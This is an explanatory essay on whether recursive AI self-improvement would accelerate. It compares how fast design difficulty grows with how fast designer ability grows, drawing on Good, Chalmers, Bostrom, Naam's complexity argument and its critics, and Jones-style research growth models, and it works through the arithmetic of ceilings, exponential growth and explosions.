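# Does designing smarter minds get harder faster than the designers get smarter?

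## The feedback loop and the two quantities that compete in it

An intelligence explosion is self-reinforcing growth in the ability of artificial intelligence (AI) in which each round of improvement comes faster than the last. In the proposed feedback loop, people build an AI that is good at designing AIs, and it designs a successor that is an even better designer, which does the same in turn. Parts of this loop already exist, since AI companies use their systems to write code, analyse research papers and generate training data, according to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). People disagree about whether the loop would speed up once AI did most of the work. Smarter designers get more done, but smarter minds may also be harder to design, and the writer Ramez Naam, among others, has argued that the difficulty grows faster than the designers'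 ability.

### Good's argument and its missing premise

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, first described the loop in print in a 1965 paragraph. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines than people can. Good argued that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

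These premises establish the first step but not the rest. Suppose the machine, after long effort, produces a successor one per cent better than itself, and the successor, after longer effort, produces one better by a tenth of one per cent. Everything Good assumed would be true, but there would be no intelligence explosion. The argument also requires that added intelligence produce enough further design progress. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) treats this as the central open problem and calls it the return on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further a system improves when it applies its improved thinking to improving itself.

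The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) stated the missing premise in *The Singularity*. His proportionality thesis is that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If people can build an AI 10 per cent more intelligent than themselves, that AI can build one at least 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and so on. Gains of 10 per cent compound, so a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. Chalmers's argument needs the thesis to hold only for some type of AI that people can build, and only for enough generations to get far beyond the human level.

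Chalmers also described how the feedback loop might fail. There could be an upper limit to intelligence, or intelligence might correlate poorly with skill at design. Returns could also diminish, so that a 10 per cent gain leads to a 5 per cent gain in the next generation and 2.5 per cent in the one after. If the gains kept halving, intelligence would level off about 21 per cent above the starting point, no matter how many generations followed.

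Chalmers called diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but still thought the thesis had some plausibility, at least on an intuitive measure of intelligence (the same argument can fail on a different scale). His evidence was that modest differences in human ability seem to produce enormous differences in what people design. For example, Turing helped create the computer, while the average person designs nothing of comparable importance. This suggests that a somewhat better mind does much more design work, but it doesn't show how much more work the next mind requires.

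### Design effort and resistance to improvement

The proportionality thesis also leaves out time. It concerns what each generation is able to build, and Chalmers had to add a separate assumption, that the machines run on fast hardware, to conclude that the generations would follow quickly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom included time from the start in *Superintelligence* (2014), where the rate at which a system's intelligence increases equals "optimization power" divided by "recalcitrance". Optimization power is design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort each further gain requires. If a project puts in 100 units of effort a month and each point of intelligence requires 20 units, the system gains five points a month. If both numbers double, it still gains five.

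Resistance can rise or fall. Designers usually make the easy improvements first, so the remaining ones are harder. Bostrom's counterexample is a jigsaw puzzle, where the edges are easy and the middle is slow, but the work gets easy again near the end because few pieces remain. He suspected that resistance would be low around the human level, partly because a machine that had just learned to read properly could absorb a whole library within weeks. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group post on that chapter, objected that developers would surely exploit such an easy source of improvement on the way to human level, leaving little to gain from it afterwards. The objection has held up well, since language models absorbed much of the internet while still far below human ability at most tasks.

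Design effort comes partly from people and partly from the AI. Bostrom's "crossover" is the point where the AI's own contribution exceeds everything people add from outside. Well before the crossover, a better AI speeds up the next improvement too little to notice. *Superintelligence 6* illustrates this with Google. If the company made web searches 10 per cent faster, employees who spend about 0.5 per cent of their hours searching would save 0.05 per cent of their time, and the next improvement would arrive about 1.0005 times as fast.

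The feedback can be strong past crossover. In one of Bostrom's illustrations, outside effort alone doubles a system's ability every 18 months. Once the AI's effort matches the outsiders', the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and the system becomes a thousand times as able in just under 18 months. Much of that speed comes from falling resistance. If resistance is constant and the AI supplies all the effort in proportion to its intelligence, Bostrom's equation gives steady percentage growth. He offered these curves "for illustration only", as MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* points out in answer to a critic, and expected physical limits to intervene. He also made a qualitative claim, which matters more here, that a fast rise is possible even if resistance increases moderately, provided that design effort increases fast enough.

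The answer depends on how much harder each mind is to design than the last, and on how much more design work each mind can do than its predecessor could. Evidence that improvements are getting harder is therefore inconclusive unless it is compared with the growth in what the designers can do.

### Exponents and elasticities

Comparisons like that usually describe each quantity's growth with a power law, in which one quantity is proportional to another raised to a fixed power, called the exponent. The area of a square, for example, is its side to the power 2, so doubling the side multiplies the area by four. With an exponent of 3, doubling one quantity multiplies the other by eight, and with an exponent of one half, by about 1.4. Power laws are convenient because doubling has the same effect from any starting point.

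If the total work needed to reach intelligence I grows as I to the power k, we can call k the difficulty exponent. When k is 2, a mind twice as intelligent takes four times as much total work to reach. If a mind of intelligence I does design work at a rate that grows as I to the power a, we can call a the output exponent. When a is 1, a mind twice as intelligent does twice as much design work in a month. Bostrom's resistance is the work needed to add one more point of intelligence, whereas k describes how the total work grows. Constant resistance therefore corresponds to k = 1, and resistance that rises in proportion to intelligence corresponds to k = 2.

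Economists often express the same information as an elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent change in an input. If a laboratory hires 1 per cent more researchers and its research output rises by 0.6 per cent, the elasticity is 0.6. In a power law, the elasticity equals the exponent. In other relationships the elasticity can vary, so an estimate made at one level of ability may not hold at another.

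### Three kinds of growth

*Why AI may not foom*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a test that needs no calculus. The test sorts the available improvements from best value to worst, groups them into batches that each double the AI's ability, and compares the work each batch takes with the work the previous batch took. The post assumes that an AI with twice the ability works twice as fast (an output exponent of 1), so the break-even point is when each batch takes twice as much work as the one before. The table shows how long successive doublings take if the first takes two years and, for simplicity, the designer's speed changes only when a doubling is complete.

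| Work for each doubling, compared with the last | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 2 years | 1.5 years | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Twice as much | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| 3 times as much | 2 years | 3 years | 4.5 years | 6.8 years |

The top row shows acceleration, which an intelligence explosion requires. The middle row shows exponential growth, in which the AI improves by the same percentage every year. In the bottom row, growth slows because the amount of work increases faster than the designer's speed. If a mind with twice the ability worked four times as fast, the break-even point would move to a quadrupling of the work. The growth equation turns this comparison of the two exponents into an exact condition.

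Writers disagree about how fast growth must be to count as an "explosion". Sebastian Benthall's *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom, applies the word to exponential growth. This usage is loose, because exponential growth can be very slow. Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, by the computer scientist Ed Felten, points out that a bank account at 1 per cent interest grows exponentially but takes about 70 years to double. Felten doubted that faster growth was a realistic possibility, because almost nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. In a comment on the post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that the human population had done so over the long run, with its growth rate rising from 0.001 per cent a year to 1 per cent. This precedent shows that growth rates can rise, but it gives no reason to think that progress in AI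 design would follow the same pattern.

### Slowing down is different from stopping

In Benthall's own model, intelligence keeps growing without exploding. He assumed that resistance, like design effort, rises linearly with intelligence. The ratio of effort to resistance therefore settles towards a constant, and the system gains roughly the same number of points each year. At ten points a year, going from 100 to 200 takes ten years, and going from 1,000 to 2,000 takes a hundred. The percentage growth rate keeps falling, but the system eventually reaches any given level.

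Benthall is right that linear growth is not an intelligence explosion. He also infers that such a system carries much less risk of catastrophe, but that depends on the rate of growth, which the model doesn't specify. Linear growth could mean ten points a year or ten points an hour. He is also wrong that Bostrom never mentions rising resistance, which *Superintelligence* discusses more than once.

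A complete stop requires something stronger, such as a physical ceiling or gains that shrink as quickly as those in Chalmers' halving sequence. Some pictures of the loop hide this difference. Yudkowsky introduced the problem with the first nuclear pile, started in Chicago in 1942, in which each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones and the reaction doubled every two minutes. If the average had been below one, the reaction would have died out. He meant this as a simple starting case rather than an argument by analogy, and he was right to be cautious. *Why AI may not foom* objects that a mind that runs out of quick insights can still make progress through slower, more exhaustive search, whereas a pile below its threshold cannot sustain its reaction.

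### Effort and calendar time

In the top row of the table, each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before but arrives sooner, because the designer is also getting faster. The designer works twice as fast on the second doubling as on the first, for example, and so finishes it in three quarters of the time. Improvements to the same AI can therefore get harder and still come faster, though people who argue about an intelligence explosion sometimes cite the growing difficulty as if it ruled out the speedup.

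In 1985, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out an argument that isolates the effect of speed. Chalmers calls it the "speed explosion". Suppose that computers double in speed after every two years of research, and that AIs running on those computers take over the research. After the first doubling, the researchers think twice as fast, so their next two years of work fit into one calendar year, the following two into six months, and the whole endless series into four years. This assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that real chip-making has needed growing amounts of labour and capital to keep its pace, and that factories can only turn out a new generation of chips so quickly.

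The chip industry, where the designers are human, also shows the distinction. For decades computing power doubled on a regular schedule, but each doubling took more research than the last, and the industry kept to the schedule by greatly increasing its research budgets.

### Quantities that can be counted

Both exponents are hard to measure because intelligence has no agreed unit. Much recent work therefore tracks measurable quantities instead, such as algorithmic efficiency and effective compute. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of AI performance. If reaching a certain test score took 100 units of computing last year and takes 25 today, algorithmic efficiency has risen fourfold. Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A laboratory that triples its chips while its algorithms become four times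 as efficient has twelve times the effective compute.

These measures fit the loop because computing power and efficiency together determine how much AI labour a laboratory has. Ord writes the amount of AI labour as the product of the two. If a company's chips can run 1,000 AI researchers, and those researchers halve the computing each one needs, the same chips can run 2,000, all of whom can look for the next saving. Difficulty is then measured by how much research it takes to double efficiency again.

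Ord points out that a model built with this substitution describes an "efficiency explosion", or a labour explosion, in which the AIs become cheaper and more numerous without becoming smarter. He regards it as something like a lower bound, since the AIs doing the research could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and presumably would where that was more effective. Even if he is right, there is still no model of growth in intelligence itself.

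## Naam's argument and its arithmetic

Ramez Naam, a science fiction writer who has taught at Singularity University, made his case in early 2014 in two posts for the novelist Charles Stross's blog. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, had used the word "Singularity" in a 1993 essay for the time when machines more intelligent than people take over technological progress. Vinge expected such machines to create still more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale". If each generation arrives sooner than the last, the gaps eventually shrink to seconds, a scenario often called a "hard takeoff". In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Naam agreed that people could in principle build minds more intelligent than their own, but thought that a hard takeoff was almost certainly wrong.

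His reason was that most interesting problems scale worse than linearly, so a problem twice as large takes more than twice the work. His main example was computational chemistry, which calculates how atoms and molecules behave. When Naam wrote, a dollar bought trillions of times as much computing as it had when the field began in the 1950s, but the calculations were still hard. An exact answer requires solving the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics. This is infeasible for more than a few electrons, so chemists use approximations. Even with the fastest and least accurate of these, the computing required grows with the square of the problem's size, which Naam writes as N².

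Suppose a chemist gets a trillion times as much computing power. If the work grows in proportion to the size of the molecule, the chemist can handle molecules a trillion times as large. If the work grows with the square of the size, the molecules can be a million times as large. If every extra particle doubles the work, the chemist can add only about 40 particles.

Naam suggested that designing minds is also a problem of this kind. In the second post, *Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye*, he wrote that a mind of intelligence 2 is probably more than twice as hard to create as a mind of intelligence 1. The difficulty might rise with the square of intelligence (a difficulty exponent, k, of 2), with the cube (k = 3), or exponentially.

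*The first AI probably won't be very smart*, a LessWrong post, reaches the same conclusion without relying on chemistry, using only the tendency of the easiest improvements to come first. Naam's version goes further by putting numbers on the difficulty, so we can check what follows from them.

### Baumbart's spreadsheet

Paul Baumbart, a reader of the first post, put the idea into a spreadsheet, and Naam presented the resulting graph in the second post. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern reproduces the graph's caption, which contains the spreadsheet's rules, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Intelligence means "ability to do A.I. R&D", and a mind of intelligence 1 can create a mind of intelligence 2. If difficulty grows with the square of intelligence, a mind of intelligence 2 is four times as hard to create as a mind of intelligence 1.

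These rules are enough to rebuild the calculation. If difficulty grows as the square of intelligence and a mind of 1 takes one unit of work to create, a mind of 2 takes four units. A mind of 1 must therefore do four units of work in one turn to create a mind of 2. A mind of 2 has twice the research ability, so it does eight units, enough to create a mind of 2.83 (the square root of eight). That mind does 11.3 units and creates one of 3.36. In general, if difficulty grows as the kth power of intelligence, a mind of intelligence I creates a successor of intelligence 2 × I^(1/k).

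The gains shrink, and the sequence approaches a ceiling, the level at which a mind can create only its own equal. When difficulty grows as the square of intelligence, the ceiling is 4, because a mind of 4 does 16 units of work in a turn and takes 16 units to create. For any k above 1, the ceiling is 2 to the power k/(k − 1). The table gives the first few minds in each sequence, starting from 1. In the exponential case, each extra point of intelligence multiplies the difficulty by about 2.72, the base of natural logarithms.

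| How difficulty grows | After 1 turn | 2 turns | 3 turns | 4 turns | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion (k = 1) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | None |
| k = 1.1 | 2 | 3.76 | 6.66 | 11.2 | 2,048 |
| k = 1.5 | 2 | 3.17 | 4.32 | 5.30 | 8 |
| Square (k = 2) | 2 | 2.83 | 3.36 | 3.67 | 4 |
| Cube (k = 3) | 2 | 2.52 | 2.72 | 2.79 | 2.83 |
| Exponential | 2 | 2.69 | 2.99 | 3.10 | 3.15 |

Naam concluded that almost any non-linear difficulty prevents a runaway. Under these rules, he is right that every k above 1 leads to a ceiling, but the ceiling's height is extremely sensitive to k. The process stops at four times the makers' ability when k = 2 and at about two thousand times when k = 1.1. In his first post, Naam did allow for a takeoff if difficulty is "very close to" linear. Nobody was close to knowing k precisely enough to tell these cases apart.

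Naam described the exponential curve as the lowest line on the graph, but by the caption's rules a cubic curve would settle at 2.83, below the exponential's 3.15. Either the graph had no cubic curve or Baumbart used a steeper exponential. Exponential growth eventually overtakes any power, but between 2 and 3 the cube rises 3.4-fold and the exponential only 2.7-fold, and these minds never get far beyond 3.

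### The 70 per cent figure

In the original version of his first post, Naam wrote that if designing intelligence is an N² problem, an AI twice as intelligent as the entire team that built it could design a new AI only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. "That's not escape velocity," he added. It would be worse than a slowdown, because each new AI would be less intelligent than the one that designed it.

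Naam's figure of 70 per cent is the square root of 2 divided by 2. Under a square law, doubling a designer's ability multiplies the intelligence of what it can build by 1.41. If the team's intelligence is 1, Naam applied this factor to a starting value of 1, as if the team could build only its own equal, and got 1.41, which is about 70 per cent of 2. But in his example the team had just built an AI with an intelligence of 2. The factor should apply to that value, which gives 2.83, so the new AI is 41 per cent more intelligent than its designer.

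Gwern found the claim baffling for a simpler reason. An AI can easily copy itself, so the best design available to it is never worse than its own.

Naam has since corrected the mistake. In the updated post, the AI designs one 40 per cent more intelligent than itself, which designs one 19 per cent more intelligent still, and intelligence approaches a limit of twice its starting level. These numbers match the table's square row, where the AI starts at 2 and approaches 4. The 70 per cent figure still circulates, partly because Gwern's essay quotes the original post.

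After the correction, the argument closely resembles Chalmers's case of halving gains. If the team could build an AI only 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, a square law would put the ceiling 21 per cent above the starting point, the same as in Chalmers's case.

### Where the ceiling comes from

The corrected arithmetic still produces a ceiling, but only because of unrealistic assumptions about how the designers work. One is that every mind designs its successor from scratch. A mind of 4 spends a whole turn doing 16 units of work to produce another mind of 4, which it could have had immediately by copying itself. Real designers start from the existing design and the research behind it, and if work accumulates like this, the ceiling disappears.

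Every mind also gets the same amount of time. Naam gives no reason in his argument why a mind of 4 should stop after one turn. In two turns it would do 32 units of work and create a mind of 5.7. If every mind had ten times as long, the ceiling in the square case would be 40 instead of 4.

If each mind instead keeps working until it has created one twice as intelligent as itself, intelligence has no ceiling, even if every design starts from scratch. The first doubling takes one turn, the second two, the third four and the fourth eight, so intelligence reaches 16 after 15 turns and 1,024 after 1,023. This growth is linear, as in Benthall's model, so Naam could still be right that there would be no hard takeoff, if the exponents are what he supposed.

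Computing power raises the same issue as time. Naam acknowledged that the curves leave out hardware improvements from outside, though he said they include any better hardware the AI designs for itself. Gwern objects that Naam looks only at how much improvement a fixed amount of computing produces. One could equally look at how much computing each doubling of intelligence takes. That amount rises steeply, but an AI that can obtain more computing can keep improving.

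Baumbart also assumes that the amount of design work a mind does is proportional to its intelligence, so that the output exponent (a) is 1. He guaranteed this by defining intelligence as the ability to do AI research. The definition is legitimate, but under it a k of 2 means that a mind with twice the research ability takes four times as much research to create, and the amount of computation needed to simulate a molecule is not evidence for that.

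On a different scale, such as one based on test scores, the output exponent might be 2. The sequence would then run 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on without slowing, even if difficulty grew with the square of intelligence.

The starting point is also doubtful on Naam's own view of how AI would develop. The spreadsheet begins with makers who create something twice as capable as themselves, but in the first post Naam argued that the first AI more intelligent than a human would be far less intelligent than its makers combined. Those makers would number in the tens of thousands, counting the people who developed its hardware. He made a related point about companies such as Intel, which already apply a great deal of combined human and computer intelligence to improving their own tools.

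The square rule gives absurd results if we start it where Naam thought AI would start. Suppose that the team has 10,000 equally able members whose abilities simply add up, and that the first AI matches one of them. Its intelligence is 0.0001 on the team's scale. By the formula, it creates a successor of 0.02, which is 200 times as capable as itself. The next AI reaches 0.28, and the one after that is slightly more capable than the whole team. This forecast is not credible, because it implies that one researcher working alone could do the same. But it comes from the same rule as the ceiling of 4. The rule makes weak minds so easy to design that it predicts a very fast takeoff below the team's level, even though it rules one out above that level.

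### What complexity theory measures

Naam's case for a high difficulty exponent rests on an analogy with computational complexity theory, which studies how the computing required by a problem grows as the problem gets larger. One of his examples is the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Ten cities allow 181,440 possible trips, and 20 allow about 61 million billion. Good algorithms avoid checking every trip, but the time needed to guarantee the shortest one can still grow exponentially.

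Naam later extended the analogy to all "NP-hard" problems in *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, a debate with the journalist George Dvorsky. These problems are at least as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and Naam thought that exponentially more computing produces roughly linear progress on them. He also cited the falling productivity of drug research as a sign that the same thing happens outside mathematics.

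The drug example is closer to what Naam needs, because it concerns research. Complexity theory measures the work of running a method, whereas an AI designer's main job is to find a better one. Difficult research can make the computing easier. For example, a chemist might spend years discovering an approximation that makes every later calculation a thousand times faster.

It is also unclear what N should stand for when the subject is minds. In a chemistry calculation, N is the size of the system. Naam uses the intelligence of the new mind instead, but gives no reason why a mind twice as intelligent should be like a molecule twice as large. He calls the comparison an analogy, and it can't be much more than that.

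### Worst cases, typical cases and proteins

Gwern argues against the claim that complexity will keep AIs only slightly better than people at important tasks, and that AI will therefore have only small long-term effects. Naam's claim was narrower, since he expected AI of human level or above to be "a big deal", but many of Gwern's objections still apply to Naam's analogy.

The first is that results in complexity theory often concern the worst case. An NP-hard problem may be hopeless in some versions but manageable in the ones people care about. Gwern reports that researchers have found exact solutions to travelling salesman problems with as many as 85,900 cities. Satisfiability problems, which involve deciding whether any combination of true and false values meets a list of conditions, are also NP-hard in general, but engineers routinely solve them to check software and prove theorems. One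 planning program that Gwern describes handled a problem with more than a million variables and 140 million conditions.

Approximation helps even more. By 2007, researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that was at most 0.05 per cent longer than the shortest possible one. Removing the last fraction of a per cent can take an enormous amount of computing, and a delivery company may not need that precision. An AI designer is in a similar position, because each step of the feedback loop requires only a better mind, not the best possible one.

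People can also change the problem. A warehouse robot that navigates badly can follow barcodes on the floor, so its owners don't have to wait for robots that see as well as people. Gwern cites the remark, usually attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, that we will predict stable processes and control unstable ones.

Naam listed protein folding among the problems that remained hard despite the growth in computing, and noted that some important cases were exponentially difficult. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, and biologists had spent decades trying to predict the shape from the chain. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of most of the proteins in a blind test about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them. It had learned from more than 100,000 shapes that biologists had already determined, and it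 compared each protein with related ones from other species instead of simulating the physics of folding.

The general problem remains as hard in the worst case as it was in 2014, but natural proteins aren't worst cases. Evolution has favoured chains that fold reliably, and this gave the neural network regularities to learn. Naam was describing how the computation needed by particular methods grew, and a different method avoided that growth.

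AlphaFold 2 still depended on decades of laboratory work, and predicting a single stable shape is only part of understanding how a protein behaves. Anyone estimating a difficulty exponent for protein research would have to count all of that effort. The example weakens the link between complexity theory and Naam's conclusion, but it doesn't show that k is low.

Complexity theory is still useful against careless versions of Good's argument. A designer with twice the computing power may make far less than twice the progress, as the chemist with only 40 more particles shows. Even a very intelligent AI won't be able to solve some problems exactly, and its designs may rely on approximations that turn out to be wrong, a risk Naam mentions. This is some reason to doubt that design work grows only in proportion to intelligence, but no reason to choose an exponent of 2 rather than 1.1. Even in Baumbart's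 model, that choice makes the difference between a modest improvement and an enormous one.

### More speed, more computers and more copies

Complexity theory deliberately leaves out constant factors, such as the speed of the computer or the quality of the code, so two designers can face the same steepening problem while one works a thousand times as fast as the other. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who notes that the limits complexity theory describes would plausibly apply to human brains as well. To outdo people, machines would only need better rules of thumb than the ones evolution gave us, not perfect solutions.

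A constant-factor speedup helps more with some problems than with others. If the work grows with the square of the problem's size, a hundredfold increase in speed allows a tenfold increase in size. If every added element doubles the work, the same speedup allows fewer than seven more elements. A constant factor also leaves the exponents unchanged. In Baumbart's model it acts like a longer turn, raising the ceiling without removing it. In a model without a ceiling, it makes every step quicker but doesn't determine whether the steps speed up or slow down.

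An AI could also use more computers. Gwern thinks that a thousandfold or millionfold increase could make the next improvements in intelligence possible, and suggests ironically that a human-level AI might manage "only" a few dozen doublings. That estimate is too high if difficulty grows with the square of intelligence, because a million times as much work would then make a mind a thousand times as intelligent, which is about ten doublings. That would still be an extraordinary change, but someone has to build and power the computers, which takes time regardless of how difficult the design is.

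The first reply to Naam, *The Singularity Is Still Closer Than It Appears* by the novelist William Hertling (2014), is mainly about copies. Hertling agreed that there would be no hard takeoff and added another reason: an AI that wants to improve itself has to test its ideas. Suppose it runs on 10,000 computers and has 1,000 ideas, each of which takes ten hours to train and two to test. If every trial needs all the computers, the AI can try only one idea at a time, and a round of improvement takes 1.4 years.

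But Hertling expected a slower but equally important transformation. If computers double in power every 18 months, an AI that once needed 10,000 of them will need about 100 after ten years and one after twenty. Its owners could then run thousands of copies, or run one copy thousands of times as fast. He compared this with chess, which only a few hundred or a few thousand people play at the highest level, though many millions of computers can run a program that beats them all. On this view, AI could transform the world even if nobody ever designed a more intelligent one.

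Hertling's second argument weakens his first, though he didn't combine them. Once the same AI needs only 100 computers, the original 10,000 can test 100 ideas at a time, and a round of improvement takes five days. Ten years after that, the same computers can test all 1,000 ideas at once, in 12 hours. The delay would persist only if the AIs grew so large that each test still occupied the whole cluster. The speedup in this example comes from chips improving on schedule and requires no improvement in the AI's ability to design minds, so it is weak evidence about Naam's exponents.

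### Small advantages

Gwern's remaining reply is that a small difference in ability can have large consequences, especially where there is competition. In chess, many small advantages in choosing moves add up to a large advantage over a game, and a still larger one over a match. In 2016, the best chess program was rated about 3,358, while Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player in history, peaked at 2,882. If we ignore draws, that gap implies that the program would win about 94 per cent of games against Carlsen at his best, and 99.8 per cent of five-game matches.

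Gwern makes a similar point about brains. A mouse has 284 times as many neurons as a fly, and a human has 113 times as many as a cat. Gwern doubts that intelligence rises in proportion, so each added neuron presumably contributes less than the last. Yet humans came to dominate the planet. We have no agreed scale for measuring how much less each neuron contributes, and evolution added neurons without designing anything. But the comparison does show that a resource can have diminishing returns and still produce very large effects.

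Naam could accept both examples without changing his mind, because they concern how much a given amount of intelligence matters, and he was writing about how quickly intelligence would grow. The examples are stronger evidence against the idea that a ceiling would make AI safe or unimportant. Even in Naam's corrected example, improvement ends at four times the research ability of the entire team that built the first AI. Gwern also calls "escape velocity" a straw man, arguing that neither Good nor Vinge required intelligence to grow without limit. That is fair, but Vinge did predict that the steps would get shorter and shorter, and Naam was entitled to dispute that prediction.

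Small advantages would affect the speed of the loop if they also accumulated in research. A project may involve hundreds of decisions about which experiment to run and which result to trust. A designer who gets slightly more of them right might finish far more projects, just as a player who chooses slightly better moves wins far more games. If intelligence is measured on a scale such as test scores, the output exponent could then be well above 1. Progress might still speed up even if difficulty grew with the square of intelligence.

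## The condition that separates explosion, steady growth and slowdown

Suppose we drop Baumbart's rule that every mind designs its successor from scratch, and keep the others. Reaching intelligence I still takes I^k units of work in total, but earlier work now counts, so a designer only has to do the remainder.

When difficulty grows with the square of intelligence, a mind with intelligence 1 represents one unit of past work. It does four more units in its turn, and the total of five is enough for a mind of 2.24 (the square root of five). That mind does 8.9 units, which raises the total to 13.9 and intelligence to 3.73. The third turn raises intelligence to 5.37, past the ceiling of 4 in Naam's version, and after ten turns it is 18.2. Intelligence keeps growing without a ceiling, and the gains settle towards two points a turn.

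### The three cases

The general rule comes from how long a mind takes to become 1 per cent more intelligent. If total work grows as I^k, a 1 per cent gain adds about k per cent to the total, so the extra work is proportional to I^k. The mind works at a rate proportional to I^a. The time it needs is the extra work divided by this rate, so the time is proportional to I^(k − a).

If we count points of intelligence instead of percentages, growth is proportional to I^(1 + a − k). The extra 1 is there because 1 per cent of a larger number is more points. (Readers who know calculus can get the same result by differentiating I^k with respect to time and setting the answer equal to I^a.)

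There are three possibilities:

- If a is greater than k, each percentage gain takes less time than the last. The doubling times shrink by a constant factor, so even infinitely many of them add up to a finite time. This is an explosion, and the formula gives infinite intelligence on a definite date.
- If a equals k, every percentage gain takes the same time, and growth is exponential.
- If a is less than k, each percentage gain takes longer than the last. Intelligence then grows as a power of time, and the power is 1/(k − a).

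The table compares this version with Baumbart's. Like his spreadsheet, it sets the output exponent (a) to 1.

| Difficulty exponent (k) | Ceiling if each mind starts from scratch | Growth if work accumulates | Time for each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | Explosion | 0.71 times |
| 1 | None | Exponential | The same |
| 1.1 | 2,048 | As the tenth power of time | 1.07 times |
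| 1.5 | 8 | As the square of time | 1.41 times |
| 2 | 4 | In proportion to time | 2 times |
| 3 | 2.83 | As the square root of time | 4 times |

Naam's main conclusion still holds after the change, since there is no hard takeoff if a is 1 and k is 2. But intelligence never stops growing, and growth at k = 1.1 is now hard to tell from exponential growth for the first several doublings. Even if difficulty grows exponentially, intelligence has no ceiling, though each extra point eventually takes almost 2.7 times as long as the one before.

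In the test from *Why AI may not foom*, k is about 0.58 if each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, 1 if it takes twice as much, and about 1.58 if it takes three times as much.

### Jones's research equation

Economists have studied the same competition with human researchers in place of AIs. In an influential model that Paul Romer published in 1990, a fixed number of researchers improves technology by a fixed percentage every year, and twice as many researchers double the growth rate. The economist Charles Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that this conflicts with the record of industrialised countries. As Jones (1998), in *Growth*, explains, a growing population would make the growth rate itself grow exponentially, and nothing like that happened in the twentieth century. His alternative is now the usual starting point for models of AI research:

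dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. In the AI version, A is usually algorithmic efficiency. L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that sets how productive each one is. A larger δ makes everything happen sooner but doesn't change the shape of the growth.

The exponent λ allows for duplication of effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.6, they make only 1.52 times as much, because some of them repeat each other's work or get in each other's way.

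The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a team of fixed size achieves the same percentage improvement every year, as in Romer's model. If β is 0.5, the team's yearly percentage improvement falls to 71 per cent of its original value once technology has doubled. The absolute improvement is still 1.41 times as large, because earlier discoveries help with later ones. Jones (2004) calls this "standing on shoulders" in *Growth and Ideas*.

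At β = 1, the team adds the same absolute amount every year, and above 1 even that amount shrinks. Jones compares the second case to a pond stocked with 100 fish, where each fish may be harder to catch than the last.

If β is above 0 and the number of researchers is fixed, technology's percentage growth rate falls. Yet technology in rich countries has improved at a fairly steady percentage rate for generations. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) attributes this to growth in the number of researchers. It shows that if the research workforce grows at a steady rate, technology eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. If λ/β is 0.8, for example, a workforce that grows by 5 per cent a year produces technological growth of 4 per cent a year.

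The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r. When research input grows steadily, technology doubles r times for each doubling of that input.

### Replacing the researchers with AI

If AIs do all the research, the size of the research workforce depends on the technology. With C for the amount of computing power, the amount of AI labour is L = C × A. (A must then be the efficiency of running AIs, not only of training them.) Putting this into Jones's equation gives

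dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

If computing power stays fixed, the percentage growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ − β), so it rises over time if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r is above 1. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gives the same threshold. The equation has the same form as the one for accumulating work, with λ as the output exponent (a) and β as the difficulty exponent (k).

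Each doubling of efficiency doubles the AI workforce, which multiplies research output by 2^λ, but it also makes the next percentage improvement 2^β times as hard. Progress accelerates if 2^λ is larger than 2^β.

More computing power speeds up research but doesn't change the threshold. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of chips makes research 1.52 times as fast from then on, whether the growth rate is rising or falling.

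In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) state the condition in elasticities. Acceleration is self-sustaining if a 1 per cent increase in A makes A rise more than 1 per cent faster. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, existing knowledge contributes 1 − β, or 0.5 per cent, and the larger AI workforce contributes λ, or 0.6 per cent. The total is 1.1 per cent, which is above the threshold.

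Their version also covers cases where efficiency doesn't translate fully into research ability. The elasticities along a feedback loop multiply, so if a 1 per cent gain in efficiency increased the AIs' effective labour by only 0.5 per cent, the loop would contribute 0.3 instead of 0.6, and the total would fall to 0.8. The same λ and β would then lead to a slowdown.

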